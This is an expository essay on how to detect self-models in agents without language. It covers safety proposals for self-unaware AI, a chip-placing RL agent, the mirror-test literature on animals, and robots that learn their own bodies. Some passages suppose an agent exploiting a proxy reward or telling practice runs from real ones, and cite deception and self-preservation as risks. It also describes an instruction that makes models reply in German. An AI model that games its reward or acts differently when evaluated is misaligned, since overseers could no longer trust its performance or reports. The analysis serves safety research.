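# Mirror-test analogues and learned self-models in agents without language

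## What a self-model is, and how to look for one in a system that cannot answer questions

A self-model is information that a system holds about itself and uses to predict or to choose. A person who ducks under a low beam without looking up uses one, since the movement depends on an estimate of their own height. The definition does not require consciousness, so a robot that has measured its own arm and uses the measurement to plan its reach also has a self-model.

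A language model can be asked about itself, but its answers are weak evidence of a self-model because it learned from text in which people discuss language models. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes an instruction to reply in German if the reader is an AI and in English otherwise, and some language models do reply in German. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Awareness*, a review of the field, report the suspicion that such apparent self-awareness may be sophisticated pattern recognition. Still, an answer gives an investigator somewhere to start. A network that plays a video game, a controller that drives a robot's joints or a program that lays out a computer chip cannot answer questions, because it outputs only joystick movements, motor voltages or coordinates. To find out whether it contains a model of itself, an investigator has to examine its behaviour, its training or the numbers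 inside it. Researchers who study animal minds have long had the same difficulty. Li and colleagues observe that animals give no self-reports, so the evidence that they monitor their own knowledge depends on how people interpret their behaviour.

### Why a designer might want no self-model

The question matters in practice because some researchers have proposed AI systems that lack models of certain things. *Thoughts on Human Models*, by Kumar and Garrabrant, asks for more work on systems that do not model people. Their main reason is that human audits of such systems would be more reliable. Suppose an AI designs a city's transit system and engineers inspect the design. If the AI has no information about human judgement, a design that looks good to the engineers probably is good. An AI that models human judgement may have found a design that pleases the engineers more than it serves the city,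 so their approval is weaker evidence. Kumar and Garrabrant add that only a small design change separates a system with an accurate psychological model of people from one that manipulates them. They make no argument against self-models.

*The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (Byrnes, 2019) proposes a question-answering system whose model of the world contains no entity marked as itself. Such a system might learn from the news that a supercomputer in Mexico runs an AI project and never connect the project with its own computation. Byrnes reasoned that to steer the world, a system needs information about its own operations (it has just written a 1 to a certain register) and about their effects (programmers read the 1 and change their behaviour). Without the first, it cannot link its decisions to their consequences, so it has no basis for deception or self-preservation.

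Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "Scientist AI" that estimates the probability of answers and takes no other action. They describe it as having no persistent goals and no built-in situational awareness, meaning no standing information about what it is or its place in the world. It keeps no memory between queries. They concede that a hidden agent inside it might infer its situation from the wording of a query, and they recommend keeping references to the AI out of queries or asking about an imagined world in which the AI has no influence. They also consider narrow agents, such as driving systems, whose makers restrict what the system learns and what it can do. They think these restrictions reduce the risk of losing control but do not eliminate it.

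Support for the idea has since weakened. About two weeks after his first post, Byrnes wrote in *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* (2019) that self-unawareness was "entirely unnecessary" for a safe oracle, and that cutting off reflective information might damage a system's picture of the world, since a record of how it arrived at a belief is useful. He later added a note to that post withdrawing his enthusiasm for the whole direction. The newer version of the Scientist AI does not depend on self-unawareness either. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) allow their system to forecast the effects of its own published answers, and base their safety argument on training that never rewards it for those effects.

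So the lack of a self-model is a contested safety property, and probably not a necessary one, but a designer who wants it has to check for it. Here, "restricted system" means an AI system that is trained in only one domain and whose designers intend it to lack models of humans and of itself. Byrnes hoped that engineers could formally verify self-unawareness, but a commenter on the post replied that nobody could tell in advance whether a system would be self-unaware. If the commenter is right, the designer needs a test that can show, after training, that a self-model is absent, which is much harder to find than a test that can show one is present.

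### Five things the term can mean

"Self-model" covers at least five kinds of information.

1. The body: its shape, its size and the way it moves. A robot arm that can predict where its gripper will end up after a given command has a body model.
2. Effects: which changes follow from the system's own actions and which would have happened anyway. The raw material is contingency, the statistical dependence of what an agent senses on what it has just done.
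3. Location: which of several visible objects or places is the system itself. A robot that watches a room through a ceiling camera might plot itself as one more obstacle and never treat that obstacle as the thing its motors move. It would have information about itself and still fail at self-identification.
4. Confidence: how likely the system's own answer or action is to be right. Psychologists call the monitoring and use of such information metacognition.
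5. The training situation: that the system is the product of training, that some score shaped its behaviour, that the present run is a trial or the real thing. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) treats awareness of one's own training procedure and reward signals as separate from recognising that one is an AI, and from telling an evaluation from real use.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for another. An arm with a precise body model may have no estimate of when its predictions will fail. A medical image classifier that refers doubtful scans to a doctor may track its confidence well, though it has no body. *Just aware enough* (Meertens, Lee and Deroy, 2026) argues that awareness in an artificial system can be sophisticated on one dimension and minimal on another, which matters especially because so many artificial systems are specialised. In a healthy adult human all five come together,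 so an observer who sees one in a machine is inclined to assume the rest. Even the mark test, in which an animal carries a mark that it can see only in a mirror, provides evidence at most about the body and location.

Some published scales of self-awareness nevertheless rank such abilities in levels, and their vocabulary varies. *The Reasoning Trap* reserves "self modeling" for the highest of five levels, at which a system predicts its own behaviour and reasons about its own limitations. A robot's knowledge of its arm would not count as self modeling under that definition.

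### An agent trained by reward: the chip placer

Many of these systems are trained by reinforcement learning (RL). An agent observes something, acts, and sooner or later receives a numerical score for the result. The training program then adjusts the agent to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The agent learns a policy, a rule that maps what it observes to what it does.

A hypothetical RL network places components on a chip and does nothing else. Engineers have built real systems like it, and the details here follow *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020). A chip contains some large blocks, called macros, and many small logic cells. At each step the network receives the partly filled canvas and the next macro, and its policy assigns a probability to every position on a grid. The surrounding software rules out positions where the macro would overlap another or cross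 the edge, as *DiversePlace* (2026) explains, and fixes the macro at the chosen position. After the last macro is placed, a conventional method spreads the small cells around the macros. The reward is 0 at every step except the last, when it is −(W + λC), where W estimates the total wire length, C estimates the wiring congestion, and λ sets how much congestion counts. One run from empty canvas to final score is an episode, after which the canvas is cleared for the next one.

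Such a placer may act without containing a self-model. Byrnes counted a traditional RL agent as self-aware because its models give a special place to "its own actions". But only the training program has to keep a record of the actions, which leaves open whether the network represents them as its own.

An efference copy is the brain's internal copy of a motor command, which it can use to predict what it will sense next. When your eyes turn, the image slides across the retina, but the scene seems to stand still because the brain accounts for the movement it commanded. If you press gently on your eyeball through the lid, the scene jumps because the eye muscles received no matching command. An engineer can give an artificial agent something similar by feeding its last action back to it as an input. This input only records the last command, so the agent still needs to learn what its commands do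 before it has a model of them.

For the placer, the five meanings come out very unevenly.

A chip-placement agent has no body. The nearest equivalent is the limit on its actions, since it places one macro per step on a grid and cannot move it afterwards. A network that represented this limit might keep space free for large macros still to come, but training on reward could produce the same habit without such a representation.

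A model of its own effects would be of little use to the placer, because nothing on the canvas changes during an episode except through the placer's choices. It would be more useful in the setup that *On Joint Learning for Solving Placement and Routing in Chip Design* (2021) describes, where a conventional router or a second RL agent lays the wires afterwards and the total wire length is the reward for both tasks. A placer there could represent how much of the score came from its own choices and how much from the router's.

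The question of location does not apply to the placer, because no object on the canvas is the placer. It would apply only if designers had several placers work on one chip and showed each one the positions of all the others.

Confidence is harder to identify. A policy that spreads its probability over many positions may be uncertain, or those positions may be about equally good. Better evidence would be the placer passing chips to a conventional tool, at a small penalty, for exactly the chips it would have laid out badly.

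Designers have the most reason to check whether a placer represents its own training situation. Measuring the real wires takes too long during training, so placers commonly learn from a quick estimate that, for each group of connected components, adds the height and width of the smallest box around them. A placer that represented that it was being scored on an estimate could favour layouts that score well but wire up badly. It might also carry information that distinguishes practice chips from chips that will be manufactured. However, training could also lead a placer to exploit the estimate without representing any of this.

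The placer would still have some information about people, so its restriction is a matter of degree. Kumar and Garrabrant warn that even abstract tasks reveal something about those who set them, and *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) goes much further by learning the reward itself from layouts that human experts made.

### Present information and used information

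The definition of a self-model requires that the system use the information, which is easy to forget when looking inside a network. Suppose a researcher records the placer's activations h, the numbers its units produce as it works, and trains a probe, a small classifier, to predict from them the number of steps z remaining in the episode. If the probe succeeds, h and z share information, written I(z; h) > 0 in information theory. This shows that the information is present, but not that the placer uses it. Its presence is hardly surprising, since the canvas shows how many macros are in place and almost any processing of the canvas would preserve that count.

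To show that the placer uses the count, the researcher has to intervene. With forty macros still to place, the researcher leaves the canvas unchanged and alters the activations so that they encode two. If the action probabilities shift towards what the placer normally does near the end of a layout, the placer uses the count. If they don't shift, the placer doesn't use it, at least in the form the probe found. Even if the placer does use the count, "forty macros left" may describe only the canvas, and not an episode or the placer itself.

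A system can also be adapted to its own properties without representing them. For example, training can fit a controller to an arm of a certain length without any activation representing that length. With a longer arm, this controller would keep missing its target, while one with an adjustable body model would correct itself after some practice. The two might perform identically on the original arm, so good performance under familiar conditions doesn't show that a system has a self-model.

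### Why a failed test is weak evidence

A test for a self-model can give false positives and false negatives. A false positive occurs when a system passes without having the self-model, and a shortcut explanation describes how it did so. For example, the placer that hands difficult chips to another tool might have learned that chips with more than a certain number of macros score badly. It would then be responding to the number of macros rather than to an estimate of its own reliability.

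A false negative occurs when a system has a self-model but fails the test for it. The test may depend on a sense or memory the system lacks, or the task may not reward the behaviour that would reveal the model. A probe may be too simple or aimed at the wrong variable. The system may also use its self-model only in circumstances that the test never created. Language does not entirely solve this problem. Bengio and colleagues admit in their 2026 paper that non-verbal representations inside their predictor could hold beliefs that never appear in its stated explanations.

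Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let p be the probability, before the test, that the self-model is present; let s be the chance that a system with it passes, and f the chance that a system without it passes. After a failure, the probability that it is present is

p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)).

With invented but not unreasonable values of p = 0.5, s = 0.6 and f = 0.1, a pass raises the probability from 50% to about 86%, while a failure lowers it only to about 31%. Three failures on independent tests of the same quality would bring it to about 8%, but tests are seldom independent. If all three miss for the same reason, for example because the system gains no reward in any of them for using the self-model, the second and third failures add almost nothing.

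The most important number for certifying a restricted system is s. It is also the hardest to measure, because measuring it requires systems already known to have the self-model. Engineers could build some by fitting the placer with a module that tracks the placer's errors and affects its choices, then check whether the test detects the module. This is worth doing, because a test that misses the module is useless for showing that a self-model is absent. But a test that detects it may still miss a self-model that training produces in a form nobody thought to build.

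## Mirror tests on animals

An animal passes the mark test if it uses its reflection to find a mark on its own body. Some researchers have treated passing as evidence of self-awareness for more than fifty years, and others have disputed this for much of that time. The test needs no language, so it is a natural starting point for tests on artificial agents.

### Gallup's chimpanzees

Most animals treat their reflection as another animal. In *Self-Recognition in Primates*, his 1977 account of an experiment published in 1970, Gallup wondered whether they needed more time with a mirror. He put young wild-born chimpanzees (four, according to *Simian Selves*, a history of the test) one at a time in a small cage in an otherwise empty room, and left each with a full-length mirror for ten days. At first they bobbed, called and threatened, as they would at a stranger. After the second or third day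 they did this less, and began to groom parts of their bodies they could not see directly, pick food from between their teeth and make faces at the mirror.

Gallup thought other scientists might not accept his impression that the chimpanzees now recognised themselves, so he devised a stricter test. After the tenth day he anaesthetised each chimpanzee, took the mirror away, and painted red dye on the upper part of one eyebrow ridge and the top half of the opposite ear. He had tried the dye on his own skin to make sure he could not smell or feel it. Once the chimpanzees woke, he counted how often they touched the marked spots, first without the mirror and then with it. Touches rose more than 25-fold when the mirror returned, and some animals looked at or sniffed the fingers that had touched the dye.

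Gallup also tested chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror, anaesthetising and marking them in the same way. When they first saw their reflection, they ignored the dye and behaved as if they faced another chimpanzee. This suggests that the successful animals had learned to recognise themselves during their ten days with the mirror. Rhesus, Java and stumptailed macaques given up to 21 days with the mirror never used it to inspect themselves, and they ignored the dye. Gallup later gave one crab-eating macaque more than 2,400 hours with a mirror over five months, with the same result. He concluded that chimpanzees have at least a rudimentary concept of self and that monkeys probably do not.

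### Infants, and the usual order of events

Beulah Amsterdam, a developmental psychologist, published a version of the mirror test for infants in 1972. She put rouge on the child's nose and watched how the child behaved at a mirror. Bard, Todd and colleagues note in *Self-awareness in human and chimpanzee infants* that she and Gallup worked independently. In *The Mirror Test*, Gallup, Anderson and Shillito consider her procedure less rigorous than the original, but the ages at which children show each response are well established. Towards their first birthday, children mostly smile and babble at the reflection. During the second year, many become coy or avoid it. Some use the reflection to investigate the mark at around 18 months, and most do by the age of two.

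Animals that pass usually go through three similar stages. They first respond socially to the reflection, then make repetitive or peculiar movements in front of the mirror, and finally use the mirror to look at themselves. Researchers interpret the second stage as contingency checking, in which the animal seems to be testing whether the image moves when it does. This stage matters most for a theory of how recognition works, because the reflection is the only thing in view that copies the animal's movements as it makes them. Experimenters can remove this cue by replacing the mirror with delayed video. But contingency checking is also the hardest stage to identify, particularly in an animal without a face or hands like ours.

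### Results from other species

Most positive results outside the apes come from very few animals. *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish* (Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments on the cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish, and collects pass rates for several species. The table combines the paper's figures with those from other experiments.

| Species | Animals | Result |
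|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 97 | about 40% passed |
| Orangutan | 6 | about 50% passed |
| Gorilla | 15 | about 30% passed |
| Asian elephant | 3 | 1 passed |
| Bottlenose dolphin | 4 | all credited with a pass |
| Magpie | 5 | 2 passed; a larger replication found no effect |
| House crow | 6 | 4 responded to the mark; a second team's 5 birds did not |
| Cleaner wrasse | 18 | 17 passed |
| Beluga whale | 4 | 2 inspected themselves; 1 of these passed one mark test |

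The magpie result attracted attention because birds lack a neocortex, the part of the mammalian brain that many scientists had thought necessary for self-recognition. In 2008 Prior, Schwarz and Güntürkün put small stickers on the throats of five magpies. In front of a mirror, two of the birds scratched at coloured stickers but not at black ones, which are invisible against black feathers. A different team repeated the experiment in 2020 with more magpies and could not reproduce the effect. They did not claim to have refuted the first study, but because only two birds had passed in that study, the case for self-recognition in magpies is now weak.

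Dolphins cannot touch their own heads, so experimenters measure whether they turn the marked area towards the mirror. *Mirror self-recognition in the bottlenose dolphin* (Reiss and Marino, 2001) reported that two dolphins did so. *Precocious development of self-awareness in dolphins* (Morrison and Reiss, 2018) described twelve tests on two young dolphins. One passed five of its nine tests, and the other passed one of three. In three of the nine tests, the marker pen malfunctioned and left a faint mark or none. In two of these, the dolphin still showed the site to the mirror more than before, and the researchers counted both as passes. An animal that inspects a spot where there is little or nothing to see may be responding to the feel of the pen or to its memory of earlier markings. *Through the looking glass* (Loth, Güntürkün and colleagues, 2022) described a better control, in which researchers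 marked dolphins around both eyes at once, with visible dye on one side and transparent dye on the other, so that both sides would feel the same.

In the most recent study, *Evidence for mirror self-recognition in beluga whales (Delphinapterus leucas)*, Mildener, Buchman and colleagues (2026) gave four whales at the New York Aquarium access to a mirror. Two of them, a mother and her daughter, showed a wide range of self-directed behaviour. Both then took mark tests, and the mother passed one test in a series. A single pass is weaker evidence when an animal is tested repeatedly. If an animal that does not recognise itself has a 10% chance of passing each test by accident, its chance of passing at least one of five independent tests is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The self-directed behaviour of both whales is therefore better evidence than the single pass, though it depends more on the observers'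 judgement.

Ahmad, Reiderman and colleagues (2025) carried out 135 mark tests on wild baboons. In *Wild recognition*, they complain that most studies in this field have used very small samples of captive animals and left out a control condition.

### The cleaner wrasse

The experiments on cleaner wrasse have the best controls of any outside the apes, and they have also raised the most doubts about the test. Cleaner wrasse eat parasites off larger fish. In *If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications* (2019), Kohda, Hotta and colleagues gave ten of them a mirror. Seven attacked it on first sight. Over the next few days the attacks declined and the fish began to behave oddly, for example by swimming upside down towards the glass. The team then injected a small brown mark under the skin of the throat in four fish. A wrasse has no hands, but it can scrape itself against a rock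 to remove a parasite. Three of the four scraped their throats, a total of 37 times. None did so when it had no mark, a transparent mark, or a brown mark with the mirror covered. The researchers marked four other fish on the head but did not count their face-scraping as evidence, because wrasse often scrape their faces anyway.

Gallup objected that a fish that feeds by spotting parasites may react to anything that looks like one, without recognising itself. Kohda and his colleagues had anticipated this objection. A wrasse bites parasites it sees on other fish, so a built-in reaction should have made their subjects bite the mirror. They also put the same marks on the glass itself and saw neither biting nor scraping.

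A subtler version of the objection is that seeing a parasite on any fish makes a wrasse scrape itself. The 2022 experiments tested this by placing marked fish on either side of a transparent barrier, so that each could see a neighbour with a brown throat mark. None of the six scraped in two hours, although all six had already passed the mirror test. The mark looked much the same in both cases, but the neighbour's movements did not match the subject's own, as a reflection's would. The experiment is therefore good evidence that this match, called contingency, matters.

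Touch is harder to exclude, since an injection under the skin may leave a faint sensation. When Kohda and colleagues injected the mark about 3 mm deep instead of less than 1 mm, the fish scraped about as often without a mirror as with one (2.5 and 2.75 times an hour). Fish with the standard shallow mark never scraped their throats without a mirror, so it probably does not itch much. Blue and green marks, injected the same way as the brown ones, caused no scraping even with the mirror. Scraping therefore takes more than a faint sensation and the sight of any spot, but a faint sensation might be enough if the spot looks like a parasite.

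All fourteen fish in the standard 2022 tests passed. Gallup and Anderson had proposed that animals with no experience of mirrors should fail, as Gallup's unexposed chimpanzees had. But when Kohda's team marked nine inexperienced wrasse, five scraped their throats within two hours, though less often than experienced fish. The team admitted that sceptics would take this as evidence against self-recognition, but pointed out that Gallup had tested two unexposed chimpanzees and watched them for half an hour.

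In *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish*, Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) marked nine wrasse that had never seen a mirror, uncovered a mirror the next morning and filmed the fish. Seven attacked the reflection. All nine then spent a period approaching it, tilting their bodies and apparently gazing at it. Six scraped their throats within two hours, the quickest after about half an hour, and each began only after this behaviour had stopped. One more scraped later, and two never did. Sogawa and colleagues argue that learning by association could not work so fast. They think the fish already had a sense of self and needed only to find out that the reflection was their own.

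The timing is interesting, but this conclusion goes too far. Animals can learn some associations in very few trials, and these fish had between half an hour and two hours with an image that copied their every movement. All nine received the brown mark, so there was no inexperienced fish with a transparent mark for comparison. The transparent-mark controls come from earlier experiments on fish with days of mirror experience. The team has also changed its interpretation of the behaviour. In 2019 it classed upside-down swimming and dashes along the glass as contingency checking, but in 2025 it classed such movements as exploration of the mirror by a fish that has already recognised itself.

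Photographs provide a different kind of evidence from mirrors because a still picture does not move with the fish. Kohda, Bshary and colleagues (2023), in *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans*, found that wrasse with no experience of mirrors attacked pictures of themselves and of strangers alike. After passing the mirror test, they attacked pictures of their own face less, even on a stranger's body, but continued to attack a stranger's face on their own body. They had evidently stored something about the face in the mirror. It is less clear from the drop in aggression whether they stored it as their own face or as a harmless one.

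The team's interpretation of a pass has changed more than the behaviour of the fish. In 2019 they wrote that a wrasse could pass without being self-aware, because it might only treat the reflected body as part of its own, which they called self-referencing. In their 2025 paper they concluded that self-awareness is probably widespread among vertebrates. Frans de Waal, a primatologist who treats self-awareness as a matter of degree, was cautious from the start. In *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness* (2019), he thought that classing the scraping as mirror-guided self-inspection required a generous interpretation.

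### Anaesthetic and ordinary face-touching

The ape results have drawn criticism too. Heyes (1995), in *Self-recognition in primates*, pointed out that experimenters had always counted touches without the mirror first, only hours after the anaesthetic. A drowsy chimpanzee touches its face less than usual. As it recovers, it touches its face more, and some of those touches will land on the marks by chance. The count of mark touches would then rise when the mirror appeared, even if the animal never looked into it. Some of the studies she cited found that monkeys touch their faces less often than chimpanzees do, so the same explanation could account for their failure.

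Heyes also objected that Gallup had published only group totals. A 25-fold rise in a total could come largely from one animal. Other researchers reported modest increases. In a 1993 study, thirty chimpanzees touched their marks an average of 2.5 times without the mirror and 3.9 times with it. The standard deviation of the second figure was 8.0, so a few animals must have done most of the touching. In another study, only one of eleven chimpanzees touched its marks more when the mirror was there.

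Heyes considered Gallup's unexposed chimpanzees an inadequate control. They seem to answer her objection, because they recovered from the same anaesthetic and did not touch their marks. But a chimpanzee that believes it is facing a stranger may be too busy with social displays to touch its face at its normal rate. Heyes made this argument about chimpanzees watching films of other chimpanzees.

She proposed an experiment that would settle the matter. Observers would count touches to the marked brow and ear (M) and to the unmarked brow and ear (U), with the mirror present (1) and absent (0), and calculate

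(M₁ − U₁) − (M₀ − U₀).

Recovery from anaesthetic should raise M₁ and U₁ by about the same amount, so its effect cancels out. A habit of touching one ear more than the other raises M in both conditions, so that effect cancels out too. A positive result would mean that the animal touches the marked places more because of what it sees in the mirror.

In *Chimpanzees recognize themselves in mirrors*, Povinelli, Gallup and colleagues (1997) made essentially this comparison and reported that the results falsified Heyes's central predictions. As Gallup and colleagues describe the results, the chimpanzees touched almost only the marked brow and ear, and did so only when they could see themselves. The timing also counted against Heyes, because gradual recovery from anaesthesia should produce a gradual increase in touches, whereas the animals' interest was strong as soon as the mirror appeared and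 then quickly faded. This is a convincing answer for the chimpanzees that pass the test, but many do not pass.

Heyes also argued that even if an ape can use a mirror to inspect its body, it need not have a self-concept. The experiment does not address this objection. Gallup and colleagues reply that an animal without a sense of self could not work out who is in the mirror. But to pass the test, an animal only has to detect that the image moves with it, match places on the image to places on its own body, and want to investigate the mark. This requires a body model and self-identification, but not the ability to think about one's own thoughts.

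### Animals trained to pass

In 1981 the psychologists Robert Epstein, Robert Lanza and B. F. Skinner set out to show that training alone could produce a pass. They taught pigeons to use a mirror to find a place to peck for food. Separately, without a mirror, they rewarded the birds for pecking at dots on their own feathers. For the test they put a dot on a bird's lower belly and fitted a small bib that stopped it from seeing the dot directly. The bird pecked for the dot only when the mirror was present. In *Self Concept and Other Daemons* (1986), Epstein argued that behaviour people attribute to a self is hard to explain partly because they acquire it haphazardly over many years, which makes the conditioning difficult to trace.

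Gallup and colleagues answer that other researchers had great difficulty repeating the result, and that the method was like teaching people the answers to an intelligence test. They add that the trained pigeons never used the mirror to preen, whereas the chimpanzees had inspected their teeth and groomed hidden parts of their bodies before anyone marked them. The last argument is the best, but if the pigeon's peck and the chimpanzee's touch can have different causes, then the response to the mark is not sufficient evidence by itself. An investigator also has to know the subject's history and what else it does at the mirror. This is a serious matter for artificial agents, most of which behave as they do because of training.

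The defenders' reply about preening pigeons does not carry over easily to rhesus macaques. Chang and colleagues trained monkeys to associate what they saw in the mirror with what they felt on their own bodies, and reported in 2017 that the trained monkeys went on to recognise themselves spontaneously. Kohda and colleagues write that the training in this line of work produced self-directed behaviour that visual stimuli alone had not. Rajala, Reininger and colleagues (2010), in *Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta) Do Recognize Themselves in the Mirror*, made a similar claim for monkeys with head implants for brain recordings. They thought the conspicuous implant led the monkeys to look more closely and so to recognise themselves.

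De Waal suggested that the implanted monkeys, which could feel the implant as well as see it, may have learned only to link the two sensations. In *Mirror self-recognition*, Anderson and Gallup (2015) also criticise attempts to engineer self-recognition in primates. Yet learning to link sight and touch could be much of what recognising a reflection involves. A monkey can presumably feel where its face is before any training. If practice in linking that feeling to the mirror is enough to change its behaviour, its earlier failure on the mirror test was poor evidence that it lacked a body model.

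### Why an animal with a self-model may fail

The clearest example of a false negative comes from the wrasse that scraped at brown marks but ignored blue and green ones. An experimenter who used only green marks would have wrongly concluded that the species cannot recognise itself.

Other animals may be just as indifferent to a harmless spot of paint. The team that tested the three elephants suggested that two of them ignored the mark because it did not matter to them. Defenders of the test check for this by putting another mark on the wrist or belly, where the animal can see it directly. An animal that touches that mark but ignores the one on its face presumably has some interest in marks. Suarez and Gallup used this kind of control in *Self-recognition in chimpanzees and orangutans, but not gorillas* (1981) and concluded that their gorillas could not interpret what the mirror showed them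 about themselves. The control helps, but touching a wrist probably takes less effort and coordination than touching the head, as Heyes remarked in another context.

Children's results vary for similar reasons. More children passed the mirror test after Asendorpf and colleagues showed them a doll with a spot of rouge under its eye and asked them to help clean it. This task made clear that a spot was something to wipe off, but gave them no new information about mirrors. Cultural differences could affect results in the same way, if adults in some places fuss over dirty faces more than adults elsewhere. Lack of experience with mirrors seems less likely to explain the variation, because Sogawa and colleagues report that toddlers and adults who had never seen a mirror recognised themselves within minutes.

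The test also favours animals that rely on sight. Because dogs learn a great deal by smell, the psychologist Alexandra Horowitz adapted the test for them by adding a foreign scent to a sample of a dog's own odour. Dogs spent longer smelling the altered sample than their plain odour. Elephants can show knowledge of their bodies without a mirror. Dale and Plotnik (2017), in *Elephants know when their bodies are obstacles to success*, had elephants stand on a mat and pass the experimenter a stick tied to the mat. The elephants had to step off to pass the stick, and they did so significantly more often than in control trials where stepping off was unnecessary.

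Some animals that fail the mark test can still use mirrors. Macaques that see food or a person in a mirror can learn to turn round towards the real thing, and two elephants that failed an early mark test used a mirror to find hidden food. Sogawa and colleagues think that animals which use mirrors this way have probably already recognised themselves, and that the mark test missed it. I see little reason to accept that from mirror use alone. A monkey can learn where reflected food is without learning that the monkey in the mirror is itself, just as a driver can use a rear-view mirror without ever seeing their own face in it.

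### What a subject needs

A mark test makes sense only for a subject with a body, or something similar, that an experimenter can change and the subject can then inspect. The subject must also be able to perceive its own image in whatever serves as the mirror. Some robots meet these conditions, but the chip-placing network does not, so an investigator could learn nothing from its failure to respond to a mark.

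The subject also needs a reason to respond to the mark. Wrasse have one because parasites harm them, and chimpanzees are at least briefly curious. An agent trained by reward may have no reason to respond unless its designers reward it for doing so, which would repeat the pigeon experiment. One way to avoid this is to reward the agent for a general condition, such as an undamaged body, and keep mirrors out of training, so that the reward cannot have directly taught it to respond correctly to its reflection.

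Finally, the experimenter needs to measure, as a baseline, how often the subject makes the same movement without the mirror, with an invisible mark, and when it sees the mark on another individual. These measurements are easy to make with an artificial agent, because an engineer can run thousands of trials from identical starting conditions, without anaesthetic, and keep copies of the agent that have never been exposed to a mirror.

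## Robots that learn models of their own bodies

Mirror experiments give only indirect evidence that an animal has a body model. Some robots learn a body model that engineers can draw on a screen and compare with the real machine. The engineers don't need a behavioural test to establish that the model exists, because they built the component that holds it. These robots therefore show fairly directly what a learned self-model can do and how much help it needs from its designers.

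The general procedure has changed little in twenty years. It starts with motor babbling, in which the robot sends random commands to its motors and records what its sensors or a camera register. A learning program uses the records to fit a function f, which takes a command a and predicts the resulting state of the body, s. The program chooses the function's parameters θ to minimise the total squared error over all recorded pairs:

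Σ ‖sᵢ − f(aᵢ; θ)‖².

To reach a target, the robot uses a planner to test commands in the function instead of on the motors, then carries out the command whose predicted result is closest to the target. The same function can support many tasks because the babbling served no particular one. The robot also keeps comparing predictions with results. If the error stays well above its usual level, the body has probably changed, so the robot babbles again and refits the function.

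### A two-joint arm with a bent forearm

Suppose an arm moves in a flat plane. Its motors set a shoulder angle q₁ and an elbow angle q₂, and a camera measures the position of the tip. The body model is

x = L₁ cos(q₁ + d₁) + L₂ cos(q₁ + q₂ + d₂)

y = L₁ sin(q₁ + d₁) + L₂ sin(q₁ + q₂ + d₂),

where L₁ and L₂ are the lengths of the upper arm and forearm, and d₁ and d₂ are angular offsets. After babbling, the fit gives L₁ = 30 cm, L₂ = 20 cm and offsets of zero. Predictions are usually right to within half a centimetre.

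Then a collision bends the forearm by 60° at its midpoint. The model still describes a straight forearm, so its predictions go wrong.

| Shoulder, elbow | Predicted tip (cm) | Measured tip (cm) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0°, 0° | (50.0, 0.0) | (45.0, 8.7) | 10 cm |
| 0°, 90° | (30.0, 20.0) | (21.3, 15.0) | 10 cm |

The jump in error shows that something has changed, but not what. Refitting the four parameters to the two new measurements leaves L₁ at 30 cm and d₁ at zero but changes L₂ to 17.3 cm and d₂ to 30°, so the damage is in the forearm. (With noisy measurements, the fit would need more than two positions.) The pattern of errors also suggests that the forearm is damaged, because a bend there displaces the tip by the same distance in every position. The same bend halfway along the upper arm would displace it by 5 to 35 cm, depending on the elbow angle.

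The refit does not reveal the shape of the damage, because a straight forearm 17.3 cm long and mounted 30° off would put the tip in exactly the same places. It identifies the forearm only because an engineer wrote equations with separate parameters for each link. A neural network might predict the tip's position equally well, but no single weight in it would represent the forearm.

### Competing models of a four-legged robot

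In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson demonstrated the procedure on a four-legged robot with eight motorised joints and no initial description of how its limbs fitted together. The robot made a random movement and recorded how its main body tilted. A program then generated 15 candidate bodies, each a different arrangement of eight limbs, that might explain the tilt. Next it searched for the movement for which the candidates' predicted tilts differed most, and the robot performed that movement to eliminate some of them. After 16 movements, the program took the most accurate candidate, used it to work out a gait in simulation, and ran that gait on the real robot.

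The program found the correct arrangement of limbs in 13 of 30 runs when it chose movements this way, compared with 7 and 8 for two versions that used random movements. More than half of the runs still produced the wrong arrangement. For the walking experiments, the researchers used the model from the run whose candidates agreed best.

The engineers then removed the lower part of one leg. The program restarted from its existing model and estimated the shortened leg's length with an average error of 2.2 cm, about half that of the random versions. The robot then walked again with a new gait. The engineers had made recovery easier by fixing the arrangement of the limbs in the model and allowing only their sizes to change, which matched the damage.

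Bongard told Scientific American that the main advance was that the robot recovered by building a model of itself. Earlier robots might have needed hundreds of thousands of movements to recover by trial and error. A planetary rover that made so many movements after being damaged might damage itself further or fall off a cliff.

### From the hand to the whole body

Bongard's candidates were simulated bodies that a person could inspect by eye. In 2019, Robert Kwiatkowski and Lipson published work that used a neural network instead. Their robot was an arm with four degrees of freedom, meaning it could move in four independent ways. Xinhua reported that it recorded about 1,000 random trajectories of 100 points each and needed less than 35 hours of training. According to Hackaday (2019), the model matched the real arm to within four centimetres, and the arm used it to pick up objects and put them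 down elsewhere.

That model predicted only the position of the hand, but in a crowded space the elbow may also hit something. Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021) therefore modelled the whole of a four-jointed arm in *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*. They surrounded the arm with five depth cameras, which measure distance as well as colour, and recorded its shape in 7,888 random positions. Their network, a neural field, takes a point in space and a set of joint angles and returns the distance from that point to the surface of the arm. A planner can use the network to check whether the arm would touch an object, even in a position the arm has never taken.

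To touch a ball, the planner keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the joint angles until the predicted surface of the arm meets the ball. In 100 simulated tasks with an obstacle, it produced 95 paths that it predicted would avoid collisions, and 92 of them did. Chen and colleagues also reused the part of the network that processes joint angles. They added two small layers and trained only these to predict the position of the hand. The error was about 0.5 cm, compared with 1.3 cm for an identical network trained from scratch.

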